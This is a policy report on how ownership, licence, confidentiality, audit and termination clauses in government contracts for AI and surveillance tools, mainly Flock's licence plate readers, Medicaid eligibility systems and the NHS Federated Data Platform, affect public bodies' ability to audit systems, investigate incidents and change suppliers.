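# How data-ownership clauses in public AI contracts limit government oversight

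## Who holds the data, the logs and the model

Governments buy artificial intelligence from private vendors under contract, much as they buy other software. Police forces rent camera networks that read licence plates, and welfare offices buy tools that score benefit claims for signs of fraud. Each purchase also determines, in the contract or by default, who keeps the input data, the usage logs and the model. If the vendor keeps too much of this, the public body may be unable to check whether the system works, find out what happened after a failure, or switch suppliers, even though it remains answerable to its residents.

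Joshua Tewolde, a student in Flint, Michigan, asked Genesee County for records about its licence plate readers, cameras that photograph passing vehicles, store the plates and check them against police lists. The vendor is Flock Group, which trades as Flock Safety. Dailey (2026), in *Kettering University student sues Genesee County*, reported that the county released its contract with Flock but replied that the data in the system "does not belong to this public body", although the contract says the county owns the data. Tewolde sued in August 2026. His lawyers work for the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank. According to the center's *Tewolde v. Genesee County*, the county withheld the camera locations, the scans of Tewolde's own car and the logs of who had searched the system. The county also relied on an exemption for police investigations, so a court could decide the case without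 settling who owns the data.

Ottawa County, on the other side of the state, gave a resident a similar answer in the autumn. For *Who owns Flock camera data?*, Leach (2026) obtained the correspondence, in which officials compared Flock to a wedding photographer. They presumably meant that the county pays for the pictures but Flock keeps them.

### The layers of a system

A contract can assign at least seven things, each to a different party, but buyers and vendors often write of "the data" as though it were one thing.

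Agency data is what the public body puts into a system or what others collect on its behalf, such as case files or camera images. Generated data is what the system produces from agency data, such as plate readings, alerts and risk scores. A clause that lets a county keep "its data" may not settle whether the county owns a claimant's fraud score. The American Law Institute and European Law Institute's *ALI/ELI Principles for a Data Economy* (2023), a set of model rules for legislators and courts, has a similar category, "derived data", for data produced by processing other data. Anonymized data is data from which the vendor has removed identifying details, often so that it can use the data for its own products.

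Audit logs record who searched, changed or shared what in a system, and when, and they are rarely a single file. The activist site Have I Been Flocked's *How to Request Audit Logs* separates Flock's log of searches from its event log, which records changes to the system such as a new user or a new sharing link. Settings and thresholds, which are separate from the logs, determine how long the system keeps data, which outside agencies may search it, or how high a score must be before an official acts on it. According to the same site, an agency cannot download Flock's settings as a file, so an agency with a complete log of searches may still have no copy of the settings that governed them.

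Training data means the examples the developer used to build the model. The model is the trained software that turns inputs into a score, a match or text. It includes the learned parameters, which are the numbers set during training. The model's source code is the program as engineers write and read it. A vendor that handed over the source code but kept the parameters would disclose little, because nobody could reproduce a score from the code alone.

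### Title, licence, possession and control

"Ownership" can mean four different positions, one of which is legal title, the recognized claim that a thing is one's own. Legal title to data is weaker than it sounds, because neither US nor EU law has a general property right in information as such. A clause that names the county as owner is therefore mainly an agreement between the two signatories about what each may do with the data.

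A licence is permission to use what belongs to someone else. It can come close to ownership, because a perpetual licence may let the vendor go on using the data after the contract has ended. Often one party owns the data and another holds a licence to use it. For example, FCPS, the police service of Fort Collins in Colorado, told the public that it owns all its plate-reader data and that Flock may use an anonymized version to provide its services, which include training algorithms.

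Possession of data depends on whose servers hold it, while control is the power to decide who may see it, for how long and in what form. The American Law Institute and European Law Institute say that a party has access if it can read and use data, and has control only if it can also determine "the purposes and means of its processing". They have separate rules for contracts that give the buyer control of a copy and contracts for "simple access", where the data stays on a medium that the supplier controls. By default, a buyer with simple access may take data away only if one could reasonably expect that in a contract of that kind. The rules are not meant for public bodies that exercise sovereign powers, so they do not directly cover police contracts. Still, a police force that logs in to a vendor's website has something very like simple access, whatever the ownership clause says.

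A public buyer can own its data and still be unable to check how it was used. Flock tells its customers that they own their data. Between August and November 2024, federal agencies searched images from the first plate reader in Mountain View, California, through a nationwide search setting that Flock had turned on without police permission, according to the City of Mountain View's *City statement on Flock Safety Automated License Plate Reader System* (2026). When the city asked what the agencies had seen, Flock could not say, because it had kept no search records for those months.

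The police were partly responsible for this. The Mountain View Voice's *Mountain View police recommend terminating license plate camera contract* (2026) reports that the department audited outside access at random intervals and noticed nothing, although an administrator could have switched the search settings off with one click. Flock Safety told its Californian customers in an update that sharing settings and each instance of sharing are "fully visible at all times" to every agency. It also conceded that out-of-state sharing had occurred in some communities and that clearer guidance would have helped.

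A vendor's control over the format of logs can matter as much as its control over access to them. In a reply to a records request, quoted in Have I Been Flocked's *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data*, police said that a Flock update of 11 December 2025 removed officer names, plates and vehicle descriptions from the network audit logs. Flock said the change was meant to protect officers and investigations. The police still had their logs, but could no longer use them to find out which officer had searched for which car.

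Courts applying public-records laws have chosen differently among the four positions. For the federal Freedom of Information Act, the Justice Department's *FOIA Guide, 2004 Edition* (2004) treats control as the main test for records that a contractor generates or maintains. A right to copies alone does not amount to control. The Society of American Archivists cites *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), in which the Supreme Court ruled that research records held by private grantees were not agency records, even though the funding department had a contractual right to obtain them. State law can reach further. In November 2025 a judge in Skagit County, Washington, ruled that Flock's images from two towns were public records, and Fox News reported her explanation that the law can cover a record that an agency does not physically hold.

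### Trade secrets, confidentiality and audit rights

A vendor that refuses to show its model usually invokes trade secrecy. A trade secret is commercially valuable information that the law protects for as long as its holder keeps it secret. The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, an instruction for juries in US federal courts, requires that others do not generally know the information, that the owner has taken reasonable measures to protect it, and that it draws economic value from being secret. The second condition explains much of vendors' behaviour, because a company that lets customers pass its scoring formula around may lose the protection altogether. It therefore has a reason to refuse even a friendly buyer.

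A confidentiality clause is a promise not to pass on information the other side has shared. It can cover information that would not qualify as a trade secret, such as an unflattering test result. Under such a clause, agency staff might be able to read the vendor's accuracy report but be barred from giving it to an outside auditor.

An audit right, by contrast, supports oversight by letting the buyer or a third party inspect the system, its data or its records. Its scope matters, since a vendor could read a bare "right to audit" as covering only its invoices. *The urban right to AI* (2026) proposes a fuller version for AI in public spaces. Each contract would list the data, models, logs, interfaces and staff open to inspection by the city and independent reviewers, extend the review to important subcontractors, and name the office that can pause the system. The source of funding can also affect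 the buyer's rights. Under US defence purchasing rules, the government obtains the widest rights in software whose development it funded, according to *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025).

How much an auditor needs to see depends on the question. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small audit programs to examine other models and varied what the programs could see. Extra test queries and computing power helped more than access to a model's inner layers when the programs estimated how far its average predictions differed between two groups. Access to the inner layers was decisive for catching a developer who passed off the model's answer to one input as its answer to another. Both experiments used small classifiers the researchers had built, so the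 results are only a rough guide to a commercial product. They suggest that an agency can learn a good deal without having the model itself, if it trusts the vendor's answers.

### Who oversees, and for what

Oversight here means auditing systems, investigating incidents and changing suppliers. An audit checks whether a system works as it should and treats people lawfully. An incident investigation establishes what happened in a particular failure, who was affected and whose actions caused it. Changing supplier is the buyer's final sanction, but it is a weak threat if the buyer cannot afford to leave, a position known as vendor lock-in.

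Several bodies share these tasks, starting with the agency that uses the system. Public auditors check the agency and may have a say over its contracts. Denver's auditor, Timothy O'Brien, refused to sign the city's contract with Flock. According to CBS Colorado's *Denver auditor refuses to sign city's current contract with Flock Group*, he had learned that 80% of the people with access to the data worked outside the city's public safety department. Legislators can cancel a contract. Mountain View's council voted unanimously to do so in February 2026, after more than 250 Californian agencies had made about 600,000 unauthorized searches, according to a Berkeley police oversight board (City of Berkeley, 2026).

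Regulators set some duties that apply whatever the contract says, but others depend on its terms. Under the EU's AI Act, public bodies that use high-risk systems must keep the automatic logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control", according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. Providers have a matching duty for the logs they control. These rules apply from December 2027 at the earliest.

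Members of the public take part in oversight through records requests and lawsuits. In Dunwoody, Georgia, a resident obtained access logs showing that someone had opened cameras in a children's gymnastics room. 404 Media's *City Learns Flock Accessed Cameras in Children's Gymnastics Room* reports that Flock then agreed to stop using the city's cameras to demonstrate its product. Police in Mountain View could not check access this way because the logs did not exist there.

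### An invented example: a county scores benefit claims

A hypothetical county pays a vendor for software that gives each benefit claim a fraud score from 0 to 100. Claims that score 80 or more go to an investigator, and the county withholds payment in the meantime. The county owns "all customer data" under the contract. The vendor keeps the model, runs everything on its own servers, deletes logs after 30 days and has a perpetual licence to anonymized data.

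After a year the county's auditor compares two groups. Households that filed in Spanish made 4,000 claims, of which 400 (10%) reached the threshold. All other households made 16,000 claims, of which 800 (5%) reached it. Of the claims that reached the threshold, investigators cleared 360 of the 400 filed in Spanish (90%) and 640 of the 800 others (80%). The auditor can calculate all this from the claims, the scores and the investigators' findings, without seeing the model. But the auditor can't tell from these records why the groups differ. The model may treat a change of address as a sign of fraud, or its training data may come from a place where few people filed in Spanish. To find out, the auditor needs the model, or at least a list of its inputs and a description of the training data, and the vendor may reply that these are trade secrets.

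The following June, the number of payments on hold jumps from the usual 23 or so a week to 150. Someone may have lowered the threshold, which a dated history of the settings would show. The vendor may have installed a new version of the model, which its release records would show, or a clerk may have uploaded a damaged file, which the audit log would show. The first formal complaint arrives 45 days later, after the vendor has deleted the audit log.

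When the county decides to leave the vendor, it can demand its claims back, but it is unclear whether it also owns the scores. The investigators typed their findings into the vendor's software, which exports them only as page images. A new vendor would want the claims matched to those findings to test its own model. The old vendor keeps the anonymized claims and whatever its model has learned from them.

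| Layer | Audit | Incident investigation | Changing supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency data | Needed, to test the system on real cases | Needed, to see what went in | Needed in full, in a usable format |
| Generated data | Needed, to compare results between groups | Needed, to see what came out | Needed while past decisions remain open to appeal |
| Anonymized data | Needed only to check the vendor's own use of it | Needed if the incident is a leak or misuse | Not needed; the issue is whether the vendor deletes it |
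| Audit logs | Needed, to check how staff and outsiders use the system | Essential | A copy is needed for later complaints |
| Settings and thresholds | Needed, with dates | Essential, with every change | Needed, to carry over current practice |
| Training data | Needed to explain a bias; a good summary may do | Seldom needed | Needed only to rebuild the model |
| Model and source code | Needed to explain results, less so to measure them | Needed in the version that ran on the day | Needed only to keep the same system running |

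Access is often enough for an audit or an investigation, if it comes in time and covers the relevant data, logs or model. A government that changes supplier needs a copy. Legal ownership guarantees neither access nor a copy unless the contract specifies them.

### What each kind of evidence can prove

Contract texts are the easiest evidence to collect, but they establish only what each party may do, not what happens in practice. From Genesee County's contract alone, a reader would have expected the county to treat the plate data as its own. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses*, a guide for public buyers, warns that even the strictest contract is "not a failsafe". Contracts also cover only part of the market. Johnson, Silva and Heidari (2025), in *Want Accountable AI in Government?*, found from interviews in seven US cities that many AI tools arrive as donations, small purchases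 or new features in software a city already has, without new negotiation.

Interviews like these reveal habits that no document records, but they cover few people, who choose what to tell. *A Snapshot of Artificial Intelligence Procurement Challenges* (Autio, Cummings and colleagues, 2023) drew on interviews with 11 US officials and two workshops, and described its findings as "a starting point for discussion". Official auditors have legal powers that interviewers lack, though they examine few systems and can report only on what they obtain. Technical tests can isolate a cause, but their conditions may not resemble those in a working welfare office.

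Lawsuits can force the release of documents, but an early ruling may not settle the facts. In November 2026, a Colorado judge allowed a challenge to Boulder's license plate readers to proceed, along with a claim over the city's refusal to release one driver's images. For that decision, the judge assumed that the plaintiffs' still unproven account was true (Boulder County District Court, *Order Denying Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2026).

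Case reports from the press and from agencies come closest to showing effects, but they are a highly selected sample. Mountain View's troubles became public after a local newspaper asked for search records. The reports miss cities where nobody asks for records and failures that left no log. Accounts of agencies that switched vendors similarly leave out agencies that considered the cost of leaving and stayed.

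## What police technology contracts say

Flock runs more than 120,000 licence plate readers across the United States, according to *Despite New Updates, Flock's Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat* (2026) by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a rights group that opposes the network. Flock's customers start from a standard agreement, so the same clauses appear in many cities' contracts. Some cities rewrite parts of it, and their signed copies show which terms a buyer can improve.

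The City of Everett's *Flock Group Inc. 6/7/2024* (2024) is a one-year, $225,000 camera contract in Washington State. In March 2025, the City of Eugene, Oregon, signed a two-year, $342,000 contract for 57 plate readers. Eugene drafted its own contract, which prevails over any exhibit that conflicts with it, and attached Flock's agreement as the last exhibit. Flock's agreement includes a clause giving its own terms priority, but both sides signed an order of precedence that ranks it last. The source for a third agreement, in Berkeley, California, is the Berkeley Police Accountability Board's *Police Accountability Board Recommendations to Council* (2026). The board, a civilian oversight body, received the text less than 27 hours before the meeting where it had to discuss it.

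### What the city owns

Section 4.1 of Flock's contracts with Everett and Eugene leaves each city with "all right, title and interest in the Customer Data". Flock uses "Customer Data" to mean the data the city supplies, and Eugene's contract expressly includes the images and other data that the cameras capture. Flock receives a licence to use this data to the extent needed to provide the service, and promises not to sell it.

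However, Eugene's contract never mentions search logs. The logs are not footage, because cameras do not capture searches. The definition does include content the city provides through the service, so the city could argue that it covers searches by its own officers, but not those by outside agencies. The contract also does not specify how long Flock must keep logs. If Eugene, like Mountain View, had lacked search records for the months that mattered, its ownership clause would not have helped.

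Eugene's audit right covers more than its ownership clause does. On reasonable notice, the city may inspect and copy "any of Contractor's records that relate to this Contract". As worded, this includes any logs Flock has kept, but the surrounding sentences concern billing errors, and Flock could argue that the right is limited to those. Another city provision allows tests at Flock's premises to check that the service meets the contract's requirements. Flock must also keep its "books and records", a phrase that ordinarily means accounts, for three years after the last payment.

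By contrast, Section 5.2 of Flock's exhibit forbids the customer to reverse engineer the service or to try to discover its "underlying structure, ideas or algorithm". This wording seems to allow a black-box test of how often the cameras misread a plate, but it may not allow an attempt to work out why they misread some plates and not others. In Everett's copy, Flock's confidential information includes non-public facts about the service's performance, which could cover an accuracy report. Everett added a section under which the state's public-records law prevails over the confidentiality clause and the city need not warn Flock before it releases a document. Eugene agreed to keep confidential only information that Flock has clearly marked as confidential.

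When a city changes suppliers, the short time its footage is kept matters more than who owns it. Flock deletes Eugene's footage after 30 days, and the city must download whatever it wants to keep. The exhibit excludes access through an application programming interface, the usual way for one program to fetch data from another in bulk, unless the order form lists it, and Eugene's does not. San José's staff, by contrast, can retrieve footage for a year after the contract ends, a term the contract attributes to California law.

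### The licence over anonymized data

Section 4.3 lets Flock take the city's data, remove the identifying details and use the result to run its systems and train machine-learning models. The city also grants Flock a perpetual right to "use and distribute" this anonymized data to improve the service and for "other Flock offerings", which may be unrelated to what the city bought. Flock promises not to sell the data. The wording is the same in Everett's contract, in the City of Santa Ana's copy and in Flock Safety's *End-User License Agreement (Insight Omnia Co-Op)* (2025), a version for members of a purchasing cooperative. Eugene also kept this wording, though it overrode much else in the agreement.

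How much this gives away depends on the definition of anonymized data. Flock must permanently strip the details so that nobody can identify a person "directly or indirectly". That is a demanding standard, but the contract doesn't require Flock to test the data or report to the city. The Berkeley board objected that plate scans are easy to re-identify when they include a place and a time. Even without a plate number, a record might show an unusual car leaving the same street every morning and stopping at the same clinic. If Flock did strip the data as thoroughly as the definition requires, it might not be able to find and delete one city's share when the contract ends.

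Eugene's exhibit and the cooperative's version both list the sections that survive termination, and neither list includes section 4. A city could therefore argue that the licence ends with the contract. The word "perpetual" suggests otherwise, and the Berkeley board assumed that the licence survives.

### Changes to the platform

Under section 2.4 of the City of Everett's agreement with Flock, the company may update its platform in any way it "deems necessary or useful", including to strengthen its competitive position, without asking or notifying the city. In the same section, the parties agree that updates will not reduce the quality of the service or materially change the contract's terms.

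The Berkeley board said section 2.4 enabled Flock to switch on nationwide and statewide searches in Mountain View and elsewhere without telling the police. That reading is possible, since a new search function is plausibly an update. But opening one customer's images to other agencies changes that customer's settings, and a city could argue that the change falls outside section 2.4 or breaches the promise about terms. The board's letter cites no statement by Flock that it relied on the clause. The safer conclusion is that section 2.4 would not have required Flock to ask first.

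Section 5.3 lets Flock access footage during the retention period and disclose it to police, officials or other third parties if the law requires it, or if Flock believes in good faith that doing so is reasonably necessary to comply with legal process, enforce the agreement, or deal with security problems and emergencies. Because Flock makes that judgement, the city might not learn of a disclosure. Everett added a requirement of prior written notice, while Eugene kept the standard wording.

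Flock also owns the cameras. Under section 10.1 of Eugene's exhibit, the city may not remove, adjust or "take possession or control of" them. If it does, it risks losing its warranties and possibly the contract. According to the Berkeley board, Flock reactivated a camera in Eugene after the police had ordered it shut down, and the department learned of it from a resident.

### Liability, a sale of the company, and the way out

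Flock's exhibit to the Eugene contract caps its liability at twice the fees for the preceding twelve months. At $171,000 a year, the cap is $342,000, the price of the whole contract. It does not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Flock is not liable at all for some losses, including those from inaccurate data and the cost of buying a substitute service. It could therefore argue that it owes nothing for a misread plate or towards a replacement system.

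Eugene's contract changes much of this. If the city ends the contract because of a breach, Flock must pay the costs of selecting another contractor. Flock must also cover claims that others bring against the city over its work, without a cap. Berkeley's proposed agreement was less favourable to the city. According to the board, it capped Flock's liability at one year's fees, roughly $65,000 to $80,000 per programme. The board objected that the cap made no exception for a careless setting that gave federal agencies access.

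Under section 11.3, Flock may transfer the agreement to a company that buys Flock, without the customer's consent. The Berkeley board warned that years of plate scans and location history would pass to the new owner. Eugene's main contract requires the city's written approval for any transfer, which the city may refuse without reasonable grounds. But a change of ownership through a voluntary sale of shares does not count as a transfer unless the seller is one of the contract's named key staff, and the contract names none. A buyer who acquired Flock's shares rather than its contracts would therefore probably not need Eugene's approval.

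The contracts differ most in their grounds for termination. Section 7.2 of the agreement with the City of Everett lets either side end it early if the other becomes insolvent or fails to fix a material breach within 30 days. It does not allow the city to leave simply because it has lost confidence in the vendor, but the agreement lasted only one year. In a later agreement for Flock drones, Everett obtained a special term giving it a 365-day opt-out period.

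Berkeley's draft had the same narrow termination terms, and the board pointed out that Flock could also leave if an indictment or scandal at the city threatened Flock's reputation, while the city had no matching right. Eugene's contract has no such clause. It effectively gives the city termination for convenience, since the city may end the contract for any reason it considers to be in the public interest, pay for the work done and owe nothing for lost profits. The board proposed similar amendments for Berkeley. According to the board, Oakland approved its own Flock contract only after significant changes to the text.

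### Terms on a website

The wording of the Everett and Eugene contracts can change only if both sides amend it. Many newer customers have no such protection, because they sign an order form that refers to terms on Flock's website. The City of Monroe, Washington, has one of these forms, which the customer signs to confirm that it has read and accepts the online terms.

*Flock is altering the deal. Pray it does not alter it further*, written by Van Pelt for the activist site Have I Been Flocked, sets out the risks in Flock's terms. Van Pelt is a critic of the company and not a lawyer, but quotes the clauses at length. The online terms carried a notice that they could change, and they replaced all earlier agreements between the parties. A city might therefore lose a carefully negotiated contract by signing a new order form for one extra camera or a repair, which a council would probably approve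 without debate. Van Pelt presents this as a reading of the text and gives no case in which Flock has enforced it.

A contract on the vendor's website is also harder for residents to obtain. Iowa's public-records board decided that parts of a contract that existed only on a vendor's website belonged to the vendor, so the city had not broken the records law by failing to produce them. A district court disagreed, and the board's appeal was pending when van Pelt wrote. Flock has also asked the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which stores old copies of web pages, to exclude its site, so a city that did not save the terms when it signed may have trouble proving what they were.

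### The December 2025 and February 2026 revisions

On 19 December 2025, Flock published new online terms that no longer included raw footage in "Customer Data". Two Washington towns had argued something similar in the Skagit County case, claiming that the images were Flock's until a city downloaded them. The towns lost a month before the new terms were published, under the older wording.

The December terms also expanded the definition of Flock's intellectual property to include "intermediate or final outputs, analyses, reports, models, or other results" that the service generates. Read literally, this covers most generated data, such as an alert or a list of matches. The customer could download its own data during the retention period but had no right to export or keep copies of the outputs. Flock alone would decide the "method, timing, format, and medium" of access, so an auditor who needed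 original images with their timestamps could not insist on them under the contract.

One December clause, on training data, was stricter with Flock than the old section 4.3. It let Flock use only a small fraction of images, without identifying details, and only to improve its services. Flock could not share them with third parties.

Two months later Flock revised the terms again. *The Deal has been Altered Further* (van Pelt, 2026) compares the two texts and counts 147 changes. The new terms returned footage to "Customer Data", so the city owned it again. They also replaced the limits on training data with a perpetual licence over all Customer Data. Flock could use and disclose the data to provide the service, and use it to "support and improve Flock's products and services". Under the old section 4.3, the licence that outlived the contract had covered only anonymized data, but the new licence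 did not require anonymization.

The terms for resolving disputes also changed. Previously, the law and courts of the customer's state applied. Now the parties had to try mediation and then binding arbitration, a private hearing whose result replaces a court judgment, under Georgia law. For oversight, losing access to a public court matters about as much as the change of law, because a lawsuit can make internal documents public. The clause may not be enforceable everywhere. Van Pelt points to an Iowa statute that exempts take-it-or-leave-it contracts from compulsory arbitration of future disputes.

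The February terms kept the liability cap at one year's fees but dropped the exception for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. They also narrowed the customer's right to leave for lack of funds. Public contracts usually let a government leave if its legislature does not approve the money, partly because many states limit public debt and a multi-year contract with no exit may count as debt. Under the new wording, a customer could not use this right for "discretionary budget decisions", which would include a council's vote to stop paying for cameras.

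### The ACLU's objections and Flock's reply

Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the ACLU, warned cities that the changes appeared to reduce their control over data. He pointed to the deleted promise not to sell data, the perpetual licence, the control over format, and the new rules on liability, termination and arbitration. Flock had already answered its critics the day after the February revision in *Flock Provides Terms & Conditions Update to Make Definitions Simpler* (2026), where it mainly argued that customers "own and control their data" and that the update gave the company no new rights.

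The wording supports Flock's position on ownership. The February terms leave all title with the customer and are clearer about this than the December terms. Control is a separate question because it includes deciding what the data is used for, and a vendor that uses a city's images to improve its own products is pursuing its own purpose.

The February terms gave Flock a new right over identifiable data, contrary to the claim that it gained none. Under the 2025 terms for the purchasing cooperative, Flock could use identifiable data only as necessary to provide the service. The February terms also let it use that data to improve its products, with no end date. Flock defended the word "perpetual" as standard in the software industry and necessary for a company that serves many customers over time. That may be a good reason for Flock to have the right, but the earlier terms had granted it only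 over anonymized data.

The text is less conclusive about whether Flock may sell the data. Flock said it had removed its promise not to sell data because the promise was redundant. That explanation has some merit. The second purpose of the licence covers use and does not mention disclosure, so selling a city's footage would be hard to justify under it. Van Pelt's summary that Flock may use the data for anything it wants goes further than the clause. But without the promise, a city that suspected a sale would have had to argue from the limits of the licence instead of pointing to an explicit ban.

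Flock conceded the move to Georgia law and offered to negotiate with any customer whose own laws did not allow it. Its reply did not address the liability cap, the narrower budget exit or the control over format. Among the critics, Stanley treats the format clause as part of the February terms, while van Pelt quotes it from the December terms and does not list it among February's changes. The clause may well have carried over from December to February.

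### The August 2026 revision

Flock revised its online terms in the summer. *Building on Trust* (Haley, 2026), by the company's chief legal officer, describes the changes. Flock restored its promise not to sell data, clarified its duty to delete data after termination, and removed the words about discretionary budget decisions. It also gave up a right to disclose confidential data at a government agency's request in cases of imminent harm. Sharing customer data without permission now counts on its face as a breach, which entitles the customer to the contract's remedies.

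Haley's summary does not mention the perpetual licence, the cap on liability or arbitration. It covers the changes Flock considered most important, so the February wording on those three points is probably unchanged. If so, the terms would include both a clearer duty to delete and a licence with no end date, and a city would need the full text to know which takes precedence.

| Term | Flock's exhibit in Eugene, March 2025 | Online terms, December 2025 | Online terms, February 2026 | Online terms, August 2026, in Haley's summary |
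|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw footage | City's | Outside "Customer Data" | City's | Not mentioned |
| Flock's use for its own products | Anonymized data, perpetual | Small fraction of stripped images | All customer data, perpetual | Not mentioned |
| Promise not to sell customer data | Yes | Yes, but footage is outside the definition | Deleted | Restored |
| Liability cap | Two years' fees, with exceptions | One year's fees, with exceptions | One year's fees, no exception for gross negligence | Not mentioned |
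| Disputes | Law and courts of the customer's state | Law and courts of the customer's state | Georgia law, arbitration | Not mentioned |
| Exit for lack of funds | 30 days' notice, no penalty | 30 days' notice, no penalty | Not for discretionary budget decisions | Restriction removed |

Haley notes that none of this alters a self-contained signed agreement. Eugene's contract therefore kept its perpetual licence over anonymized data despite the online changes, while a city that signed an order form in February got the August improvements automatically. As a result, neighbouring police forces can use identical cameras under quite different terms.

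Contract terms can also vary by state. In Connecticut, for example, Flock may not share plate data for immigration enforcement (Braga, 2026, *Flock Cameras And Their Contracts Can (And Do) Have State-Specific Provisions*). Individual buyers have also continued to negotiate. Oklahoma City's council renewed its Flock contract in August 2026 and imposed oversight conditions on the company for the first time (Smothers, 2026, *City Council votes to renew contract for controversial Flock cameras*). A month earlier, the Los Angeles police were negotiating a new agreement with Flock (*LAPD Seeks New Flock Safety Deal After Data-Sharing Concerns*, 2026).

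### Whether anyone used the power

Flock says it has never sold customer data, but readers can't confirm or refute that from any version of the contract. Section 4.3 also allows Flock to train on Everett's anonymized images, but an outsider would need Flock's training records to learn whether it did.

Vendors can also act before any clause gives them the power. Because Flock controlled the software, it could remove officer names and plates from the network audit logs in an update on 11 December 2025, eight days before it published the clause on format. A suspicious clause may also coincide with an innocent practice. Stanley relays a report by Have I Been Flocked that customers appear to receive low-resolution copies of their footage without timestamps. The format clause would permit this, but an ordinary decision to save storage could also explain it, and the contract doesn't show which is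 the reason. A police force could find out more by asking Flock for the original file of one image and comparing it with the download.

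## What welfare and health contracts say

American states use software to decide who qualifies for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Private companies write the software, and the federal government pays most of the cost. In exchange, the states must own it. Flock's customers get no comparable ownership rights, so Medicaid is a test of how much public ownership of the code helps oversight.

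The main rule, 45 CFR 95.617, is a federal regulation that applies whenever federal money pays for designing, developing or installing a benefits system. The purchasing contract must give the state or local government "all ownership rights in software or modifications thereof and associated documentation". The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs Medicaid at the federal level, quotes the rule in its guidance and cites it as a legal basis for reusing software (CMS, 2020). A second regulation, 42 CFR 433.112, repeats the requirement for Medicaid systems where the federal government covers 90% of the cost. The text on FindLaw, a legal reference site, also gives the federal government a free and irrevocable licence to use and publish the code for its own purposes.

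State ownership of the code and the federal licence to publish it should help auditors, because a company can hardly claim trade secrecy against the code's owner or a federal official licensed to publish it. But section 95.617 gives states little beyond ownership. It does not provide staff who can read the code, and a state may own a program that only its contractor knows how to change. The Medicaid regulation also requires the state to agree in writing to use the system for a set period, which could make it harder to change suppliers early.

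### The exception for commercial software

The ownership rule covers anything a state installs with federal money. It has an exception because no database company would hand over its main product to win one state's business. The current wording, in FindLaw's *Software and ownership rights*, exempts operating and vendor packages sold or leased to the general public at catalogue or market prices. The 2007 printing of the regulation, also titled *Software and ownership rights*, named the database products ADABAS and TOTAL as examples.

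Despite this exception, federal money cannot be used to pay for proprietary application software developed specifically for the public assistance programmes that the regulation covers. For example, a vendor can't write a benefits calculator for a state, keep the rights and have the federal government pay for it.

This scheme is hard to apply to AI tools. Suppose a state buys a database package, a program that applies its eligibility rules, and a model that scores claims for fraud, like the one in the invented county. The vendor keeps ownership of the database package, and the state owns the rules program. If the vendor developed the scoring model specifically for welfare claims, federal money can't pay for it unless the state owns it. If the vendor sells the same model to banks and insurers at a list price, the model looks like a commercial package, and the state owns none of it. If the vendor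 then adjusts that model on the state's claims at federal expense, the state could argue that it owns the modifications, but they would be of little use without the rest of the model.

Section 95.617 also covers only software and documentation, so rights to claims data, fraud scores, audit logs and training data depend on the contract or on other laws. A state that rents a service on the vendor's servers may not be installing any software, in which case the rule may not apply. The rule doesn't cover tools bought without federal money. Federal agencies have had to explain more than once how commercial products fit under the rule. ACF, the agency responsible for family welfare programmes, did so in *Use of Enterprise Software in Automated Human Services Information Systems* (2005), and CMS did so in *Mechanized Claims Processing and Information Retrieval Systems* (2016), a letter to state Medicaid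 directors.

### Deloitte's Medicaid systems

The consulting firm Deloitte has contracts worth at least $6 billion for eligibility systems in 25 states, according to KFF Health News' *Florida's Deloitte-Run Computer System Cut Off New Moms Entitled to Medicaid*. KFF Health News, which analysed the state contracts, describes the systems as state-owned. Kenneth Smith, who leads Deloitte's human services division, also told KFF Health News that state agencies own the systems, "direct their operation" and decide which policies the systems implement.

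Ownership has not made the systems cheap or quick to repair. KFF Health News found that errors can cost millions of dollars and take years to fix, while eligible people go without benefits. Georgia's 2014 contract with Deloitte was worth $528 million by January 2023. State officials later wrote in an internal assessment that the system "lacks flexibility and adaptability", which limited their ability to serve customers and reduce errors and fraud. In the Texas Tribune's publication of the investigation, Michael Shaub, an accounting professor at Texas A&M University, said states become "very dependent on the consultant" for running complex systems. Deloitte and Georgia's Department of Community Health declined to comment, according to ArcaMax's reprint, *Medicaid for millions in America hinges on Deloitte-run systems plagued by errors*.

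Smith's account is compatible with these findings. State officials may decide who keeps coverage, but programmers, who often work for the contractor, must turn that decision into code. When Florida's system cut off new mothers who were entitled to Medicaid, either the state had given a wrong instruction or someone had coded a correct one badly. A state that owns its code can hire an independent programmer to compare the code with the instruction. Who pays for the repair and how soon it happens depend on the contract's terms for changes, not on who owns the code. A state is in a poor position to bargain over those terms when only one contractor knows the system.

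Federal funding may weaken the state's position further. In 2026 states were updating their systems to apply the Medicaid restrictions in President Trump's tax and spending law, at a cost of millions of dollars according to state documents. KFF Health News' *States Pay Deloitte, Others Millions To Comply With Trump Law* (2026) reports that states negotiate and manage the updates but the federal government pays most of the bill. A state that pays only a small share has less reason to dispute a high quotation, although it still suffers from the delay.

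Outside pressure has mostly targeted the contractors. A legal nonprofit asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Deloitte, alleging nationwide errors and unfair and deceptive practices. Smith called the allegations "without merit". In October 2025 US senators questioned Deloitte and other companies about the errors (CPA Practice Advisor, *Deloitte, Other Contractors Pressed by Senators on Errors in Medicaid Eligibility Systems*, 2025). If Smith is right that the agencies direct the systems, the contractors can answer only some of these questions, and the states would have to answer the rest.

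### The NHS contract with Palantir

England's National Health Service (NHS) has strong rights over the data in its Federated Data Platform but weaker rights over the software. The platform connects health information held by separate NHS organizations. NHS England, which runs the service nationally, awarded the contract to a group led by the US data-analytics company Palantir in November 2023. The contract could be worth £330 million over seven years, according to Digital Health's *NHS England awards £330m Federated Data Platform contract to Palantir* (2023). In its official notice, *Federated Data Platform and Associated Services* (2024), NHS England promised a platform "owned and controlled by the NHS".

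Control of the data matches that promise. Data-protection law distinguishes a controller, who decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, who acts on the controller's instructions. NHS England's *Part 2* (2025), an annex for one of the platform's national products, names NHS England as controller for all personal data and Palantir as a processor. Hospitals with their own section of the platform decide who can use that section.

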